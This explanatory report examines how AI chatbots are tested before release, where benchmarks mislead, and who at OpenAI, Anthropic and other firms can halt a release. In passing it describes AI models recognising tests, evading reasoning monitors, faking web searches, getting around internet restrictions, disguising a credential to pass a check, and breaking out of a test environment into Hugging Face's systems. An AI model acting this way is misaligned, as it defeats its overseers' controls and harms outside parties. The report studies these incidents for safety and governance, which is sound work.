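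Such a benchmark can also fail to show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues compared benchmark results with rates in real ChatGPT traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the benchmark but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real traffic. For extremism, both models had a perfect benchmark score, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. The benchmark may have measured quite accurately how the models handled hard cases, but it would have misled a manager who took it as a measure of how often users would see bad answers.

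Test questions can also be faulty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) of Google set out to write questions that people find easy and leading models sometimes get wrong. They began with 315 families of similar questions and dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question. They then audited the remaining 251 and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. A benchmark without such an audit might have counted many of these flaws as model failures.

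A high score on a hard exam is weak evidence that a chatbot will handle easy requests. Kelly and colleagues found that language models tended to do best on the kinds of question people did worst on, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did poorly at counting objects. People tend to read a model's score as they would a student's, which can mislead them because a person who can solve a difficult logic problem can usually count the mugs in a photograph, and a model may not be able to.

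### What an average leaves out

The final version of *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants with the same logic, such as the same puzzle with different names. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. They calculated an ordinary average and the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, a total of 16 correct answers.

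| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Repetition alone explains some of this drop. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. This pattern matters to a company deciding on a release. If a chatbot always fails on the same 2% of requests, testers can find them and the company can block them or warn users, but if it fails on any request 2% of the time, the same test may pass today and fail tomorrow. Averaged over the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it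 got right only sometimes.

When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four versions of a task, it usually failed on one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who tried a single wording could easily have concluded that the model had mastered the task.

How long a model was set to reason also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 16 correctly 67.6% of the time at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. A company that tests at the highest setting and releases at a lower one could therefore badly overestimate its product. A company can also shorten a model's reasoning by accident, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026.

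These scores are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed on it. Images appear in 58% of the questions, and about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for a chatbot that handles only text. The researchers also tested models without a system prompt or tools, so the results do not describe any finished product. People also made mistakes. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had kept only those that at least three out of four people solved.

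### Long conversations

A chatbot that rarely fails in a single reply can fail noticeably often over a whole conversation. If it gives a bad answer once in 1,000 replies, and each reply is independent, a 50-reply conversation has almost a 5% chance of containing at least one bad answer. Replies in a real conversation are not independent, as *Lost in Delusion* found with deluded users, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

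Some release tests now cover several messages. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent may be clear from the whole exchange but not from any single message. The company reports significant gains on all of these tests. Because OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, the results show that the new model recognizes danger better than the old one, but not how often it will miss a person in danger.

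### Models that recognize a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with the public. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. In every group of conventional tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It often recognized them by their format, such as a prompt that read like an exam question. It also mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

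A model that can recognize a test when asked may not reason about being tested unless prompted. The researchers therefore used a second program to read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests for deception and cheating, between 62% and 76% of the samples included reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. This reasoning also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replays of real conversations. Good behavior on such tests may thus be partly a response to being tested.

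Newer models show more of this awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main safety findings from OpenAI's system card for its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading programs that monitor its reasoning. The two models did about equally well on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, argues that equal scores indicate worse alignment, because such tests should become more misleading over time. This is plausible, but a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily act differently because of it.

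It is also hard to tell whether the problem is growing or shrinking. OpenAI measures a model's awareness of being tested by what the model writes in its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating there. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may have detected fewer tests or mentioned fewer of those it detected. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

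A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when the model might hide some of its behavior. It does little to explain why OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery, because the model openly flattered users who proposed bad business ideas.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with an unreleased model, addresses several of these problems. Its tests resemble real use, and models have difficulty recognizing them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, close to the rate for real conversations.

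Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed before.
4. Researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. If 12 replies in 100,000 show a certain behavior, they predict the same rate after release.
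5. After the release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step gives the company a record of how far it can trust its tests. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-4o also uses real conversations, but it shows the new model's replies to users, while simulated replies stay inside the company.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. All came from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it cannot show how a model responds to a photograph of a rash or an uploaded contract.

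### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to deceiving users about tools. Overall, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is close enough to tell a rare problem from a common one. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore could not have adjusted the April forecasts to fit the results, but those forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release.

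The researchers also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple assumption that each misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it was not more accurate on average. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so "no change" was a good guess. Simulation did better for 8 of the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

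These are the cases a company most needs to predict, so the result is encouraging. But the company learns only after the release which rates have changed. Before the release, a manager who sees a forecast that the rate of some behavior will double has to decide whether the model has got worse or the simulation is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors create this doubt. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

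To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference from its real behavior had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be better.

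Forecasts are also harder to interpret because the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt explain some of this variation. A company therefore cannot measure a single failure rate before release and rely on it for months.

### What the method has found, and what it misses

OpenAI's announcement says that simulation "helped surface novel forms of misalignment before release". The study supports a narrower claim, because the researchers did not run the audit that found calculator hacking until GPT-5.1 was in use. They knew of no other significant new kind of misbehavior in the period, so this one success is little evidence of how many other kinds the audit would catch.

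The evidence is better that testing can usefully compare models before release. OpenAI used about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it tracked. In a similar exercise with more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says such findings have informed its release decisions, but gives no example of a release it delayed or withheld because of them.

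The method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would have almost a 4% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at that rate within a year. Finding a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one, because an auditor may need to see several cases before noticing a pattern. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed that the audit would detect a new behavior once it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviors. On those assumptions, they could rule out only behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given about 1 in 233,000.

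Old conversations also reveal little about new uses. If a company gives its chatbot memory or access to email, past users will not have asked for anything that depends on it. The new model also writes only one reply, so the simulation cannot show how the conversation would continue. Early experiments with more turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. But those forecasts are of average rates, and a few very long conversations could go badly without changing an average much.

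Tools also make testing difficult, because an untested model should not send real emails or move real money. OpenAI has another model invent plausible responses from the tools. When that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, its responses were so realistic that a program did no better than chance at telling them from the real ones. Nubank also uses invented responses for any tool that changes something. This lets it check whether a chatbot requests the right transfer, but it doesn't test delays, lasting changes to an account or other side effects.

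Outsiders can use the method, but less accurately, because they lack recent conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could use this as a rough check on a company's claims but would struggle to confirm a small improvement.

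### Failures that appeared only in use

A month after announcing Deployment Simulation, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures that the company's tests had missed in an internal model. The model was built to work on difficult problems for hours or days without help. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored what it did.

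In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but it instead followed the rules of the public contest it was working on, which called for publishing them online. It spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, an automated check blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the check. Because the model's individual steps could look acceptable, a safeguard that checked them one at a time could fail to detect what they would do together.

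OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it. Staff then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

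OpenAI presents this as a success for releasing models in stages, and in large part it was. A small group found the problem, and the company stopped and changed the model before giving more people access. But the limited stage was not fully contained, because the model published its work on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it, so rolling back the model could not undo all of its effects.

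This model was closer to an automated researcher than to a chatbot, and a product that only answers messages has fewer ways to get around a restriction. The report is more relevant to products such as ChatGPT Work, which carry out long tasks for the public. But the tests failed for a reason that also applies to chatbots. OpenAI had designed them around what earlier models did, so they could not show what a more persistent model would do past the point where those models stopped.

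### Testing the version that people get

A good test can be of limited use if the company changes the product afterward. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it is supposed to refuse. The jailbreak would have given users access to the model's advanced cyberattack abilities.

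OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly check how effective that version was, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account that the repair worked.

The repair may well have worked, and OpenAI had other defenses, including monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. But blocking known attacks is much easier than blocking new ones, and the institute's first attempt had taken less than a working day. When a company fixes a fault that outside testers found, it creates a new version. The testers' findings will cover what the public uses only if they have time to test that version before its release.

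## Who inside the companies can stop a release today?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve some decisions to proceed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published conditions under which they would hold a model back. All six companies describe these arrangements in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The frameworks mainly concern catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, so they would not cover most of the chatbot failures described so far.

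### OpenAI's decision path

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

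Staff first run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more in-depth testing, such as expert red teaming. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protection against each possibility, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

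OpenAI's advisory group cannot veto a release. The chief executive or a designee makes every go/no-go decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI notes "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, so members may have to oppose the people who appointed them. However, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Employees could therefore learn that an executive had overruled the group, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

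The group can judge only the evidence that staff send it, and in 2026 there was a dispute about who was preparing that evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It adds a useful control by requiring OpenAI to write down why it accepts a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A later reviewer would then know when to reopen the decision. OpenAI refers readers to the older framework for the decision process itself.

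### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can review release decisions, demand reports, and require OpenAI's business to reduce a risk or halt a release. The committee gained a firmer position in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on certain conditions. On safety and security matters, the corporation's own directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

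These terms appear in a September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. The campaign still rates OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, because the committee seems to have used it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the Musk trial in May that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

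This testimony is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management has delayed a release. It was given under oath, but by the head of the committee, who did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee at least seems to have received some models before their release, unlike the Deployment Safety Board in the India test.

Not For Private Gain is more doubtful about the committee's capacity. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that it has its own staff. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not done so when the critics wrote. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described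 the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

The committee may have staff that OpenAI has never mentioned. If it has none, it depends on the company's managers to tell it about problems, as OpenAI's earlier directors depended on Sam Altman for information about GPT-4.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and last updated the policy page on May 26 (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

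The new version provides for Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic decided to continue developing and releasing its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, these reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger that one company adds to what already exists. For example, if one developer has released a model that could help an amateur make a weapon, a second developer with a similar model might argue that releasing it would add little danger, since the amateur could already use the first.

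The argument from marginal risk can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them, because every release makes the next one look less important. As a check on this, Anthropic's policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

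The Trust is meant to represent the public interest as well as the shareholders' interests. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces the company's original 2023 description, under which five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would elect a majority of its board within four years. Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing confirms that the Trust elects a majority and that trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

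The Trust can therefore influence a release in two ways. It can choose directors, which is slow and indirect. It can also approve or reject marginal-risk decisions, which is closer to a veto but applies only when Anthropic acknowledges relying on that argument. GovAI also notes that Anthropic can state in a Risk Report that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed, so the report would inform the public without stopping the release.

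An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, and to giving staff a way to report violations.

### When the other companies would stop

METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced models, compared 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

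| Company | Document and date | Risks covered | Provision for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chief executive or delegate decides on the advisory group's recommendation; board may reverse |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
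| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 24, 2026; page updated May 26 | Catastrophic risks | Board and Trust must approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Conditions for halting release and development |
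| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats | Conditions for halting release and development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Conditions for halting release |

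The commitments differ in strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Microsoft sorts abilities into four levels by written description rather than test scores, because it wants flexibility while methods for assessing risk are still developing.

If a company sets a condition for halting a release, employees also need to know who can halt it when managers disagree about whether the condition applies. SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, found that most companies' frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

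### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

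| Area | Median | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (measures to reduce risk) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analyzing AI risk do not exist yet. A company can appoint a risk officer or give its auditors access to release decisions without a scientific advance.

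Few of the 12 companies had committed to having an executive risk officer or an internal audit function. SaferAI's median score for having a risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its detailed description of a similar role, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each got 25% for mentioning a related one. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, which checks whether controls work and reports to the board independently of the product teams. METR had found some form of accountability in every framework, but it counted whether companies mentioned the subject, while SaferAI looked for specific commitments.

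Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has listed in advance. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A manager can satisfy a rule like that by deciding the remaining risk is acceptable.

These scores rate written commitments, so a company could score low because it never describes its strict review, or high for a policy that its managers ignore. The study also measures companies against an ideal that SaferAI helped develop, and acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's second framework, so they are better evidence of what the industry had left out in 2025 than of where each company ranks today.

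### Tone, dependence and harm to children

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably not have reached the Safety Advisory Group. The framework covers every new frontier model, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly and significantly. The update made GPT-4o more flattering, and flattery is not one of the abilities OpenAI tracks.

In the same month, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. To be covered, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. It also said it would continue to study emotional well-being. Emotional dependence can lead to death, but it fits these criteria poorly because it tends to build up over months and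 is hard to measure.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers part of the subject again, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI uses the term for organized campaigns to sway opinion or elections, and it considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing before release. Severe harm, in the framework, includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that worsened the delusions of hundreds of users in separate conversations might never cause one incident of that size.

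The other companies' policies leave similar gaps. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, so its chatbots could have flirted with children without coming near a threshold. xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and neither category describes a chatbot that praises Hitler because of old instructions about tone. METR lists two companies with a broader range, Cohere and NVIDIA. Both include unlawful discrimination, and Cohere also includes child sexual exploitation. Cohere came last in SaferAI's ranking, so a low score there does not mean that a company has overlooked everyday harms.

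These harms may go through other reviews, but outsiders know much less about them. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, but did not say who would block it. The Safety and Security Committee might have the authority, since OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to keep reducing risks to teenagers. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published a definition of a "safety and security" decision. If the term covers only catastrophic risks, the committee could halt a model because it helps hackers, but not because it encourages a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends.

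### Did OpenAI's rules require a pause in July?

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to models near the top of its scale, and critics twice accused it of breaking its own rules. The first dispute, in February, was over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Safety experts said the company had not put in place the safeguards its framework required in case a model worked against its developers' intentions. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to a High model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. The Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) describes both disputes.

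On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model still in development. Under its framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

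Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, said the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition of the Critical level. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading but said the wording was open to dispute. A model can meet the definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", but the flaws used in July may not have included the most serious kind. A model can also meet it by carrying out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

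OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether either model was Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. OpenAI later described Astra, which had no part in the breach, as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had never given that rating to the unreleased model from July.

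The public evidence does not settle whether it should have. The critics have a reasonable case under the second route, since the models reportedly worked alone for days. This also weakens the defense OpenAI used in February, and the founder of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the result, so an outsider who reads the rule differently cannot make the company stop.

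People inside the company also had chances to intervene earlier. Drawing on details OpenAI released, Not For Private Gain reports that staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The activity crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired the weakness and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these events before the breach.

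### The pause over Astra

After the breach, OpenAI halted certain work that gave models access to tools or the internet, then let each project resume once it met new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company said it wanted time to strengthen security, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It said the work had caused great cost and delay.

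On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter controls and allowed other work to continue. The main dates that followed were close together:

- August 18: OpenAI announced the training pause and said it would change the Preparedness Framework.
- August 28: It restarted the large training run.
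- September 1: It designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- September 3: It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting while it was still unsure of Astra's rating. It also had evidence that the model had improved. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around its cybersecurity limits, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modeled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may have partly recognized that it was being tested, a problem OpenAI's researchers have found in other models.

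The order of events is harder to defend. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because it had not yet specified the safeguards such a model would need. Instead, it had the model before it had updated the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and Not For Private Gain found the old version still in force in September. The critics argue that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it learned from the July breach what safeguards it needed. Either way, the company set the standard for Astra while preparing to release it, which is when a company has the strongest reason to choose a standard its product can meet.

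In its announcements, OpenAI also does not identify who ordered the pause or approved the release. Although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, the public still cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended releasing it or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision.

OpenAI employees who monitor models during training and testing have the clearest new power to stop activity. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In June, staff had let suspicious activity continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe.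 NASA's managers reversed that burden of proof before the *Challenger* launch. The rule covers security during development, not the decision to release a chatbot.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

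### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and alignment work and that no particular incident had led to the decision. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

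OpenAI slowed down after a breach and a worrying test result, while Anthropic did so without having had a public failure. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that its leaders will accept a commercial cost to be cautious. But its chief executive supported the delay, so it does not show whether the board or the Trust could impose one over the chief executive's objection.

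## Is there an engineering standard that a chatbot can be shown to meet?

No published standard gives a company a way to show that a general-purpose chatbot is under control. The leading international, American and European documents mostly govern how an organization works, which makes them process standards. A Chinese national standard is partly a performance standard because it sets numerical pass marks for a chatbot's answers, but each company writes its own test questions.

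### What a mature safety discipline has

Commercial aviation shows what a mature safety discipline looks like. It has six parts that chatbot developers would also need:

- Specification: US rules require an airliner's structure to carry the heaviest load expected in service without permanent damage.
- Margin: The structure must also carry one and a half times that load for at least three seconds without breaking.
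- Model of failure: Engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination that would must be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight.
- Tests that predict performance in use: In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upward until they broke, at 154% of the heaviest expected load.
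- Independent certification: Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has approved the design.
- Shared accident investigation: A separate public agency investigates crashes and publishes what it finds, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

A model of how a system fails lets engineers support claims that testing alone could not. By the rule of three, they would need three billion hours of flight without a failure to support a rate of one failure per billion hours. But if each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can do this calculation because they know how often each sensor fails and have designed the pair so that one cause is unlikely to disable both. A chatbot developer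 cannot safely multiply the failure rates of a model and its filter, because one ambiguous message may cause both to fail.

For software, aviation engineers rely largely on a process standard, DO-178C, rather than calculating failure rates. The standard becomes stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised every decision in it. Process standards can contribute a great deal to safety, but this one works only for behavior that programmers wrote as code.

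### When certification failed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a fatal flaw. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

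Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement MCAS caused, but had not simulated the faulty sensor, which also set off several alarms. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some FAA officials involved in certification did not know this. The FAA had also delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. OpenAI's former directors depended on their chief executive much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

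Unlike a chatbot company investigating itself, Boeing faced public investigators in several countries who had access to the flight recorders. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA kept it grounded until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate. But this oversight was too slow to prevent the second crash, which came more than four months after the first.

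### Approval without a full explanation

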